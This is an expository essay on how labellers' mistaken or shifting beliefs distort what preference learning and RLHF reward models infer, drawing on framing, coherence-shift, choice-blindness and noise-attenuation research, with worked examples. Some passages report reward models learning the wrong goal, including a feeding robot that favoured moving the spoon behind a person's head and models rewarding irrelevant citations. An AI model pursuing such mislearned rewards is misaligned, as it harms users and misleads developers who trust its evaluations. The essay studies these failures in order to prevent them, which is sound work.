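Price is a useful case because it affects a choice in two opposite ways. It is a cost, which people dislike, and it is also a clue to quality, which they like. Suppose a buyer's score for a product is $bQ - aP$, where $Q$ is quality, $P$ is price, and $a$ and $b$ are how much the buyer cares about each. The description gives the price but not the quality, so the buyer guesses that $Q = kP$ plus a constant. Substituting the guess gives

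$$bQ - aP = (bk - a)P + \text{constant}$$

If $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $k = 0.4$, the buyer's choices respond to price with a weight of $bk - a = -0.2$. A learner that uses only prices and choices will infer that the buyer hardly minds paying, when the true weight is −1. If $k$ were 0.6, the weight would be +0.2, and the buyer would seem to prefer higher prices. As with $pC$ on the cliff path, more choices of the same kind would determine $bk - a$ but not $a$.

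Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues separated the two roles of price by removing the cost in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008). Twenty people tasted wines in a brain scanner, and the researchers told them what each wine supposedly cost. Without telling the tasters, the researchers presented one wine as both a \$5 and a \$45 bottle, and another as both a \$10 and a \$90 bottle. The tasters rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it was more expensive. They weren't buying the wine, so the price could affect their ratings only through what it led them to expect. But they were rating pleasure, so the belief may have changed their experience as well as their judgement of quality. If so, there is no belief-free rating of the wine for a learner to recover.

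Labellers who can't check which of two replies is accurate may judge by length or by how careful each reply sounds. If they assume that careful-sounding replies are usually correct, the learner will infer that they favour a careful tone, whether or not they care about tone. Some surveys state the missing facts to hold such guesses fixed, but a developer can't tell labellers which reply is accurate without already knowing.

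### What people read into the wording

People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told its survival rate is 80% than when told its mortality rate is 20%, although the two statements are logically equivalent. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and many have regarded it as a clear failure of rationality.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that the right test is whether two wordings are information equivalent, not whether they are logically equivalent. Speakers don't choose their words at random, so a listener can learn something from the choice. Two wordings are information equivalent only if a listener can draw no inference that matters to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

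Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality*, a later book chapter, describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so either colour could come up more often than its number of sides would suggest. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported that it "came up black three out of six times", compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they expected.

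A listener can reason backwards from this habit. Let $C$ be a fact that matters to the listener, such as black being the rarer colour. If speakers use wording A more often when $C$ is true than when it is false, hearing A should raise the listener's estimate of the probability of $C$. Suppose a listener starts at even odds and hears that the die came up black three times out of six. With the experiment's percentages, the chance that black is the rarer colour becomes $0.83/(0.83 + 0.36)$, or about 70%. If the speaker had described the same result by mentioning white instead, the chance would be $0.17/(0.17 + 0.64)$, or about 21%, assuming that everyone who did not mention black mentioned white.

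Listeners seem to pick up on this. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass of water and an empty one and asked them, as if it were a preliminary task, to pour water from one into the other and set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Both glasses were then half full, but people who heard "half-empty" were more likely to set down the one that had started full. In follow-up questionnaires they showed no awareness of what the experiment was about, so they had apparently used the wording without thinking about it.

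Speakers' attitudes affect their wording too. Participants read about a research team that was either admired or incompetent. The proportion of successful projects was the same in both cases, but participants were much more likely to report the success rate when the team was admired and the failure rate when it was incompetent. A patient who hears about a treatment's mortality rate therefore has some reason to think that the rate is unusually high or that the speaker has doubts, so it is reasonable for the patient to become warier.

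Sher and McKenzie argue that an experimenter can't tell someone a fact without choosing how to word it. "20% mortality" and "80% survival" state the same fact, and either one gives the patient the exact figure. But a patient who hears "20% mortality" also knows that somebody chose to say it that way, which is a different event from somebody choosing to say "80% survival".

Their account has less support for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, one programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. Most people choose certainty when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when they are described in terms of deaths. Sher and McKenzie asked people which programme they preferred and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the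 certain outcome, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording therefore gives some evidence of the speaker's preference. But Sher and McKenzie regard this finding as preliminary, and they don't claim that it explains why listeners' choices reverse.

The most ambiguous word in a preference query may be the one that names the standard of comparison. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each labeller is guessing what the asker wants to know. Asking the same person twice will not expose the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. A learner that pools the answers may then treat differences in interpretation as differences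 in values.

People can also infer facts about the options from the wording. Someone asked which of two replies is less harmful may suspect that both contain something harmful and look for it. They might never have noticed a problem if they had been asked which is more helpful. But Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. A labeller whose answer changes with the wording may have drawn an inference from it, or may have had no stable view.

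### Guessing what the answer is for

Labellers usually know that their answers will train an AI system. Those answers affect how the system treats other people, and labellers who take that into account may answer differently from how they would choose for themselves.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split \$10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The participants, 213 in the first experiment, always played second and received offers of \$1 to \$6 from a human or an AI. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

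Those people rejected more of the unfair offers (\$3 or less) than people who had heard nothing about training (p = 0.01). The two groups treated fair offers alike. Participants might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, so in a second experiment, with 335 people, Treiman and colleagues told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and did not differ detectably from the group who expected to face the AI themselves (p = 0.69).

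These results don't require any change in values. Suppose someone is offered \$2, and the unfairness of the offer bothers them as much as losing \$1.50. They accept because they come out 50 cents ahead. But if they also believe that refusing will teach an AI to treat people fairly, and that is worth \$1 to them, they refuse. A learner that leaves this belief out will infer that the unfairness bothers them more than losing \$2 would.

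The stakes in the experiments were low. Only one randomly chosen round counted, and it paid 5% of its amount, so refusing a \$3 offer risked just 15 cents. People in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam on every round, which may have made them feel watched and want to look principled. The control group saw no webcam, so the experiments can't separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of a belief about training.

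Later work suggests that the effect is robust but less deliberate than it first appeared. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same general result across five experiments. When participants returned to play again and were told that this time their choices would not train an AI, those who had trained one before kept rejecting unfair offers. People's beliefs about how their answers will be used may therefore create habits that outlast those beliefs, and correcting for what people currently believe would not remove the habits.

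In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants played a game in which accepting unfair offers would have earned them more, both immediately and in a later session. People training an AI rejected the unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following an intuition about fairness more than working out what the AI would learn. If we modeled them as carefully planning what to teach the AI, we would probably misinterpret their choices too.

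None of these experiments asked people to compare an AI system's outputs, and nearly everyone who does that for a living knows what the answers are for. Labellers differ in how they think the training works. Treiman and colleagues (2023), who didn't tell participants how the AI would learn, expect that people would act differently if they knew. Someone who thought the AI was learning to maximise its own earnings might punish it more. A labeller who thinks a model is already too cautious might pick a blunter reply than they would want to read, to make the model less cautious. Another labeller with the same tastes, who thinks each answer only records a taste, would pick the reply they liked.

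### When the inference is sound and when it misleads

The diner is right to switch to steak because good restaurants really do offer frog's legs more often. Suppose instead that an experimenter flips a coin to decide whether to list them. Seeing frog's legs is then no evidence about the kitchen, and the chance that the restaurant is good stays at one half. A diner who doesn't know about the coin still raises their estimate to 86% and orders steak, which is worth 5 on average, instead of salmon, which is worth 6. That choice is rational given what the diner knows. Participants in framing experiments are in the same position, because they hear wordings that a researcher assigned at random and interpret them as they would a doctor's wording.

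People can draw correct conclusions from randomly selected options when the fact they infer influenced which options they saw. Suppose a developer draws two routes at random from those a robot actually takes. A labeller who treats the routes as typical of the robot will be about right, but one who assumes that somebody chose them because both are sensible will be wrong.

When an algorithm picks the pairs, people can be badly wrong to assume that the queries show how often situations occur. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the method, describes systems that choose which comparisons to ask, and of whom, to learn as much as possible about the reward function. Suppose only one real route in a hundred runs along a cliff, but half of the queries show one because the candidate reward functions disagree most about cliffs. The labeller is more likely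 to conclude that cliffs are a routine part of the job than to infer, correctly, that the reward for cliff routes is uncertain.

They may also revise their view of the danger, in a direction that is hard to predict. One labeller might think that nobody would keep proposing a cliff path unless it was fairly safe. Another might suspect that the developers keep asking because somebody has fallen. A learner would probably mistake the second labeller's new caution for a stronger dislike of falling.

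Even a sound inference can mislead the learner if the learner doesn't account for it. The diner who sees frog's legs on the menu in a real restaurant forms a more accurate belief and gets a better dinner, but a learner that assumes even odds still overvalues the steak. Interpreting the order correctly requires information about both the menu and what the diner inferred from it. Datasets of comparisons normally record the two options and the pick, so a developer can often reconstruct the menu, but not what each labeller inferred from it.

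## Beliefs that shift while a person is deciding

The diner who sees frog's legs on the menu forms a belief about the kitchen and then picks a dish. Leaning towards a choice can also change a person's beliefs. Once a person leans towards one of two options, they tend to judge further information about both in favour of that option. Some of their beliefs when they answer a preference query may therefore come from the answer they were already inclined to give.

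### Two job offers

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to imagine they were waiting for job offers. The students rated how desirable they found various features, such as a short commute or a private office, and how much weight they gave to commute, office, holiday and salary. After a short unrelated task, they read two offers built from the same features. A firm called Splendor offered an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid \$600 below the industry average of \$40,000 and gave little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid \$800 above the average and gave more holiday, but the commute took 40 minutes and the office was a cubicle. The students chose a job and rated everything again.

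The researchers also placed one firm, picked at random, in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. Most students chose the firm in the better location, with 92% choosing Splendor when it had that location and 72% choosing Bonnie's Best when Splendor did not. Overall, students also came to rate the other features of the job they chose more favourably than before, relative to those of the job they turned down, even though a firm's neighbourhood has no bearing on features such as how pleasant a private office is. The weights they gave to commute, office and holiday also shifted to fit the choice, but the weight they gave to salary did not. Simon and colleagues call this a coherence shift.

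The researchers ran a second experiment, with 80 more students, to check whether the shift happens before people commit themselves. They left out the location and told the students to hold off deciding because a third company might buy one of the firms and cancel its new jobs. While they waited, the students rated the features, and only then said which way they were leaning. The desirability ratings were combined into a score from −1 to 1, with higher numbers favouring Splendor. Among students who ended up choosing Bonnie's Best, the average score was −0.07 before they saw the offers, −0.22 while they waited and −0.27 after they chose, so three-quarters of the shift came before the final choice. Among those who chose Splendor, the score went from 0.06 to 0.07 to 0.11, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

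Simon and colleagues explain the shift with a network in which the links between features and options run both ways. A good feature makes an option more attractive, and an attractive option makes its features look better, until the whole set of judgements supports one choice. Most models of choice include only the influence of features on options.

The students rated desirability and importance, which are closer to values than to beliefs. No student came to believe that the 40-minute commute was shorter. But a student who rated a private office more highly after leaning towards Splendor may have come to expect to get more done in one, which is a belief. We can't tell from these ratings how much of the shift came from changes in belief like this.

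### How a leaning affects the reading of evidence

Studies of how people judge new information come closer to measuring belief. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) gave people a reason to prefer one option in advance and found that they then judged new information in its favour. People who began with no preference did the same once they developed one while deciding. In both cases, people distorted information more before the decision than after it.

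Russo's group usually measures the effect by giving participants information about the options one piece at a time, according to DeKay's (2015) review, *Predecisional Information Distortion*. Participants judge each piece as it arrives and update their preference before they see the next. If people who currently favour option A judge the next piece to be better for A than people who favour B do, their existing preferences have probably affected their judgments. Many studies also ask a control group to judge the same information without choosing between the options.

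The size of the distortion varies. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (2013) cites an average of 0.43 points on a 9-point scale for people choosing between two real wines, and 1.37 points for professional salespeople choosing between two hypothetical restaurants. According to *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* (2000), auditors distorted information less than salespeople did, but making auditors accountable did not reduce their distortion.

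Some of the evidence in DeKay's review is hard to explain except as a change in how people see the facts:

- When two flats had exactly the same feature, such as a "tasteful, newly renovated" interior, people still judged it in favour of the flat that was ahead.
- People's distortions during the decision predicted the mistakes they later made in remembering what the flats were like.
- Doctors choosing between two diagnoses marked down the evidence for whichever diagnosis was behind. A diagnosis is a belief about the patient, so their tastes should not have come into it.

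People also distort information about risk. DeKay, Patiño-Echeverri and Fischbeck (2009), in *Distortion of probability and outcome information in risky decisions*, gave participants decisions such as whether to guard against mad cow disease by banning blood donations from people who had visited England. Participants distorted their assessments of both the probabilities and the outcomes in favour of the option they preferred. On the cliff path, a person's leaning could therefore change both the $p$ they believe and how large $C$ seems to them.

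Small distortions can compound. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their current odds by the strength of the new evidence, which shouldn't depend on those odds. Russo (2018), in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, points out that distortion breaks this condition without people noticing. Suppose a labeller is 60% sure that reply A is the more accurate one, which is odds of 1.5. They then read five pieces of evidence that favour neither reply, but their leaning makes each piece seem to favour A by a factor of 1.2. Their odds rise to $1.5 \times 1.2^5 \approx 3.7$, which makes them 79% sure. Another labeller who began 60% sure of reply B would end up 79% sure of B after reading the same evidence.

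The information people see first can therefore affect their choice. DeKay reports that changing the order of the information typically moves the share of people choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points, even though everyone eventually sees all of it. However, some studies of doctors found no such advantage for early information. Paying people to be accurate does not remove the distortion. Having them consider detailed descriptions of the features before the choice began did remove it, presumably because it gave them firmer judgements.

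### Surveys that create what they measure

People will answer questions about things they have never thought about. Feldman and Lynch (1988), in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, argued that if someone has no belief, attitude or intention on a subject, a survey question can create one. The person may then use that answer to answer later questions. The answers will fit together well, and a researcher may conclude that the belief explains the attitude, when the link exists only because of the survey. Feldman and Lynch called this self-generated validity.

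*Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005) tested a version of this claim in three large field studies. The researchers used data from surveyed consumers to estimate the pre-survey purchase intentions of both those consumers and people who never took the survey. The correlation between these intentions and later purchases was on average 58% greater among people who had been surveyed, because asking them about their intentions had made them act more in line with those intentions.

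Besides drawing attention to the cliff edge, the slip rating in the Elfie experiment may have led some people with no clear idea of the risk to pick a number, such as 4 out of 5, and then draw a route to match. This would inflate $b$, the link between rating and caution.

Slovic (1995) made the corresponding argument about preferences in *The Construction of Preference*. Theories of rational choice assume that a preference stays the same however someone describes the options (description invariance) and whatever method they use to ask about them (procedure invariance). People violate both assumptions. For example, they may choose one gamble over another but set a higher price on the one they turned down. Slovic argues that people often have no complete ranking to consult, so they build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

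But some preferences exist before a person is asked about them. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply from within marketing research, argues that the emphasis on constructed preferences may have gone too far and that people bring many lasting dispositions to their choices. A labeller probably has a settled view on whether a reply should insult the user, but not on whether an explanation of photosynthesis should open with an analogy.

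### Does choosing change what people prefer?

Psychologists have long claimed that choosing changes preferences too. In the classic experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item usually goes up and that of the rejected one goes down. The standard explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they gave up, and adjust their preferences to feel better.

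Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that this design can produce the same result when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose 100 people each rate two art prints 6 out of 10. Ratings are imprecise, and half of these people would accurately rate the first print 7 and the second 5, while the other half would do the reverse. Everyone chooses the print they like more. If they then rate the prints again, this time accurately, the chosen print goes from 6 to 7 and the rejected one from 6 to 5. The 2-point gap appears only because the first ratings were wrong and the researcher can tell from each choice which print was rated too low.

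It is easy to mistake an existing preference for one that changed because of a choice. In one experiment, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating. Only 37% took the sticker they had rejected before, compared with 53% of children who had made no first choice. Slight preferences that the ratings missed could explain this result, even if rejecting a sticker didn't make the children like it less. Call the stickers A, B and C, and suppose a child picks A over B. Three rankings fit that choice: ABC, ACB and CAB. C is above B in two of them, so if the three rankings are equally likely, about 33% of children should pick B the second time without any change of mind.

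To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen had 80 people rank 15 prints twice and choose between the ones they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before the second ranking, and half chose after it. Among people who chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The prints also moved apart by 1.75 places among people who hadn't chosen yet, and the choice can't have caused that. In a second study, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose, and the averages were 1.94 and 0.94 places. Choosing may have had a real effect there, although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

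Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated and holds only in a restricted form. The results with the prints don't depend on the theorem. Researchers began to control for the problem, and Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that selective publication explained it. So choosing seems to change preferences, though less than the older experiments suggested.

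Deciding may not shift a person's beliefs when there is nothing to justify. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, gave people eight choices between a lottery and an alternative that was obviously better or obviously worse. Which alternative they saw was random, and it determined whether they took the lottery or rejected it. They then chose between each lottery and a new alternative that was a closer match. Among the 586 people who always took the obviously better option at first, those who had taken the lotteries picked them again an average of 6.05 times out of 8, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. But the first choices involved no trade-off, and the prizes and probabilities were on the screen. A labeller comparing two long replies, each with strengths and weaknesses, is more like the students with the job offers.

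Chen and Risen's objection is less damaging to the job-offer experiments. In the example with the prints, the gap appears because the researcher picked two items whose first ratings happened to be close. Simon and colleagues gave everyone the same two jobs, whatever their first ratings, so simple errors in those ratings should not make the two groups' later ratings diverge. A passing thought still could, since a student who had just sat in traffic might choose the short commute and also rate it highly, without either causing the other. In the first experiment, comparing students by the location they were randomly given would have removed this worry. Simon and colleagues compared them by the job they chose, but location determined most of the choices, so the two comparisons would largely overlap.

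A change that follows a choice comes too late to affect that answer, but it could affect the next one, and labellers in AI training often answer many queries in a row. Simon et al. (2008) noted that if such changes last, each decision could influence every later one that involves the same features. The little evidence they had suggested that the changes stay confined to the original decision.

### Labellers who miss a swap

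*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests how firmly labellers hold the preferences they report. It adapts a method from studies of choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps.

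Wu recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. Each person judged 20 pairs and explained some of their choices on a separate page, which normally showed only the reply they had picked. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the reply they had rejected instead. People pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out.

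A person who misses a swap has not always adopted the new choice. In 69 cases the person's explanation matched the reply they had originally picked, so they retained some memory of it. In 71 cases the explanation was too vague to match either reply. People defended the content of the swapped reply in only 42 cases, about a fifth. Some people may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. The page showed one reply at a time, whereas many professional labelling tools show both at once.

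In one of those 42 cases, a participant had picked a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. They then praised the swapped reply, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, for giving "specific and accurate information". They seem to have judged it accurate partly because they thought they had chosen it, although they may only have been describing the text in front of them. Nobody asked what they had thought of its accuracy before the swap. Using a method that avoids Chen and Risen's objection, Johansson et al. (2013) found that such swaps can also change what people choose later, which supports the view that choices affect preferences.

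Wu then trained reward models, the neural networks that score replies, on data with some labels reversed. Because he chose which labels to reverse, this experiment shows the effect of unreliable labels, not how common they are in real data. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when he reversed about 16% of labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss.

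Random error would produce roughly that pattern. If 90% of people prefer a reply and someone reverses 30% of the labels at random, 66% of the labels still favour it, so its lead shrinks but the order stays the same. Wu did far more damage by reversing the 30% of labels where the two replies were closest, which nearly destroyed what the model had learned. A labeller's choice between such close replies is also the most likely to depend on something accidental.

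Ghafouri and colleagues argue more broadly that, because of this kind of instability, developers should find out whether answers express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

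They also found that people who rated less consistently gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, and that removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that unstable answers cancel out around the right average.

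Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues measured what people believed about the options. Their results show that reported preferences are often unstable, but that instability can come from a changing belief, a change in what the person cares about, or inattention. A difference in belief could easily explain the most striking case in PluriHarms. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by adjusting boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a preference constructed on the spot. But the second request sounds like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor. Such a person could fear a meltdown equally both times and fail to see that the second plan might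 cause one. The three ratings of "Hello" are much harder to explain this way.

### When to ask what someone believes

Belief-correction requires knowing what a person believed when they chose. If beliefs move during a decision, the belief a person reports depends on when the researcher asks.

Suppose the walker's true $C$ is 100, and their believed $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.25 because they lean towards the inland path. A learner has worked out the product $pC$ that the walker acted on, and divides it by the $p$ that the walker reports:

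| When the belief shifts | $pC$ acted on | $C$, using the belief stated beforehand | $C$, using the belief stated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 25 | 125 | 100 |
| After the choice | 20 | 100 | 80 |

If the walker's belief shifts before the choice, the shift affects the choice, and an earlier report of the belief is out of date. If the belief shifts after the choice, as a justification, the later report describes a belief that the walker didn't act on. The learner can't tell from the reports alone whether the shift came before or after the choice.

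Russo and colleagues found more distortion before decisions than after them, and three-quarters of the shift among students who chose Bonnie's Best came before the final choice. If the walker's belief moved in the same proportions, the earlier report would give a $C$ of about 119 and the later one a $C$ of 95. Asking just after the choice would then be the better option, but this assumes that beliefs about risk shift in the same way as ratings of job features.

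People asked about their beliefs after they choose may also say whatever makes their choice look sensible. *Diverging Decisions?*, a comparison of ways for juries to reach verdicts, warns that the reasons jurors give after a verdict may carry the same biases as the verdict itself. Asking beforehand avoids this, but Feldman and Lynch argued that the question may create the belief it was meant to record, and so change the choice.

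Randomly assigning people to state their beliefs before or after choosing would show the average shift, but not how much of it came early enough to affect the answer. To measure that, researchers would need a third group to state their beliefs partway through, as the students rated the job features while they waited for news of the takeover.

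## When belief effects average out and when they bias what is learned

Mistaken beliefs can cancel out across many answers if they don't consistently favour some options over others. For example, if some labellers overestimate the danger of a cliff path and others underestimate it, the average answer could still be about right. Collecting more answers won't correct the bias if most labellers overestimate the danger.

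### A test for noise

Let $D$ be the lead in score that one option seems, to a labeller, to have over the other. It has two parts:

$$D = w \cdot x + e$$

Here $x$ lists the differences between the two options' features, such as their length or how close they run to a cliff, and $w$ lists the weight that the labeller's values give each feature. Weighting the differences by $w$ gives the lead that the option would have if the labeller knew the facts. The belief error, $e$, is the amount that the labeller's mistaken beliefs add to or subtract from that lead.

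The belief error is noise if its average is zero whatever the features are, $E[e \mid x] = 0$, and the errors in different queries are independent. If the average error varies with the features, the error is a confound. In the simplest case $E[e \mid x] = g \cdot x$, and a learner that ignores beliefs will estimate the weights as $w + g$ and treat the whole sum as value.

The division resembles one from measurement theory. In true score theory, as *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) explains it, an observation is the true quantity plus random error and systematic error. Random error takes many observations to average away, while systematic error pushes the results in one direction however many observations there are.

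Errors that average zero over a whole dataset can still bias what is learned. Suppose labellers think cliff paths are worse than they are, by the equivalent of 18 minutes' walking, and busy road crossings are better than they are by the same amount. If both come up equally often, the average error is zero, but the learner still penalises cliffs too much and road crossings too little, because each error always occurs with the same feature.

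In real preference data, people's belief errors may correlate with citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on pairs of replies from language models that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a weight of 0.285 in a logit model), but so were irrelevant citations, almost as strongly (0.273). Many users probably took a citation as a sign of support without opening it. If so, a model trained on their votes would reward irrelevant citations. But the analysis is correlational, and some users may like having links to follow, which would be a value rather than a belief error.

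Researchers judging answers to scientific questions showed a different pattern. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. When a reply's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. People who can judge sources may be less impressed by a long list of them. But these researchers also asked different questions from the public, and the two analyses adjusted for different features, so a difference in belief is only one possible explanation.

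Errors can also fail the second condition, independence. If everyone in a labelling office has heard about the same accident, their beliefs will be wrong in the same way, and each further answer from that office adds little. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate the effect of a similar possible problem, that distressing work shifts the preferences of whole teams of labellers. With 1,000 labellers in teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, the data provide about as much information as 48 independent answers. At that correlation, a team of any size provides no more information than 10 independent people. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among people who label data for AI training.

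### What noise costs

Even belief error that meets both conditions affects the estimated weights. Suppose $e$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a score scale where $\beta$ is 1. The learner sees picks, so its estimates depend on the chance of a pick averaged over all values of $e$. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives the standard approximation to this average.

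The first step replaces the logistic curve, $L(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, with a cumulative normal curve, $\Phi$, which is easier to average. The logistic curve has a slope of $1/4$ at zero, and $\Phi(\lambda d)$ has a slope of $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The slopes match when $\lambda = \sqrt{\pi/8}$, so

$$L(d) \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\, d\right)$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a normal variable with mean zero and variance $8/\pi$ falls below $d$. Now let $d$ be a true lead $\mu$ plus the belief error. The variances of independent normal variables add, so the average chance of a pick is

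$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{8/\pi + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

The last step applies the first approximation in reverse, to get back to a logistic curve:

$$L\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma^2/8}}\right)$$

The picks therefore look like those of someone with no belief error whose leads are all multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma^2/8}$, which is about 0.62 when $\sigma$ is 2. At that level, the error lowers the win rate of an option with a true lead of 2 from 88% to about 78%, so the learner infers a lead of about 1.25. Every weight shrinks to about 62% of its size, and their order stays the same. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation.

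Collecting more answers does not remove the shrinkage. The errors average zero on the score scale, but the logistic curve flattens towards the top, so an error in favour of the leading option raises its chance of being chosen by less than an equal error against it lowers that chance. The same thing happens in medical trials. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) explains that, even when patients are randomly assigned to treatment, leaving out a relevant patient characteristic biases the estimated treatment effect in a logistic model, though not in a linear one.

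The bias from noise is predictable. In simulations in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), leaving an unrelated predictor out of a logit-type model of social networks shrank all the remaining weights by roughly the same proportion, about a fifth, in every run. A confound, by contrast, can push a weight either way. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) points out that the confound's effect combines with the shrinkage, so even a confound that should inflate a weight can leave the estimate below the true value.

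Noise also makes each answer less informative. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies labellers who don't look closely enough to see how the options differ, which shrinks apparent leads in the same way. The information in an answer about two nearly tied options is proportional to the square of the shrinkage factor. At a factor of 0.62, a developer needs about 2.6 times as many answers to be equally sure which option is better. Collecting the extra answers is expensive but affordable, and for a developer who only wants to rank options, it is the main drawback of the noise.

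The order of the weights is reliable only if the errors are about equally spread out for every pair. Xing gives an example with three options, A worth 2, B worth 1 and C worth 0. People compare B with C carefully but barely look at the other two pairs. Their picks imply a lead of 0.5 for B over C, but only 0.1 for A over B and A over C. Most people pick the better option in every pair, yet no set of scores can reproduce all three leads. The closest fit gives B about 0.33, A about 0.27 and C zero, so the learner ranks B first. Belief errors could reverse a ranking in the same way if they were far more spread out for some pairs than for others.

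### Unlimited answers about the cliff path

On the cliff path, the walker's $C$ is 100 minutes and they believe $p$ is 0.2, while the learner assumes it is 0.02. Suppose the learner can ask any number of people just like the walker. Given the correct $\beta$ of 0.2 per minute, it varies the time saved until it finds where people switch.

A second group has the same $C$, but its members disagree about the risk. Half think $p$ is 0.01 and half think it is 0.03, so their beliefs are right on average. The table shows the learner's 95% interval for $C$ in each case, assuming it asks most of its questions close to the switching point.

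| Number of answers | Everyone believes 0.2 | Half believe 0.01, half 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 902 to 1,098 | 2 to 198 |
| 10,000 | 990 to 1,010 | 90 to 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 to 1,001 | 99 to 101 |

The estimate settles at the true value of 100 for the second group but at 1,000 for the first, where the interval excludes the true value from the start. In each row the intervals are equally wide, so the learner cannot use its own measure of certainty to identify which group it has been asking.

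Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a general result of this kind. Their upper limit on the error in a learned reward function includes one term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another that does not. The second term comes from a mismatch between the beliefs the learner uses to score the options and the beliefs that fit the labeller's choices. In their setting the learner's beliefs are inaccurate, but the mathematics is the same when the labeller is mistaken. An upper limit doesn't prove that some error must remain, but the cliff path shows that error can remain.

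Testing the learner on new answers would not expose the problem. With a $C$ of 1,000 and a $p$ of 0.02, it gets the right product, 20, and predicts new answers about the cliff as well as possible. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem without any false beliefs. They trained a reward model for a feeding robot on 52,326 comparisons labelled with a known reward function. It got 97.6% of new comparisons right, but it also favoured moving the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head, because the spoon had approached from the front in nearly all the training examples.

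### Two meanings of "confound"

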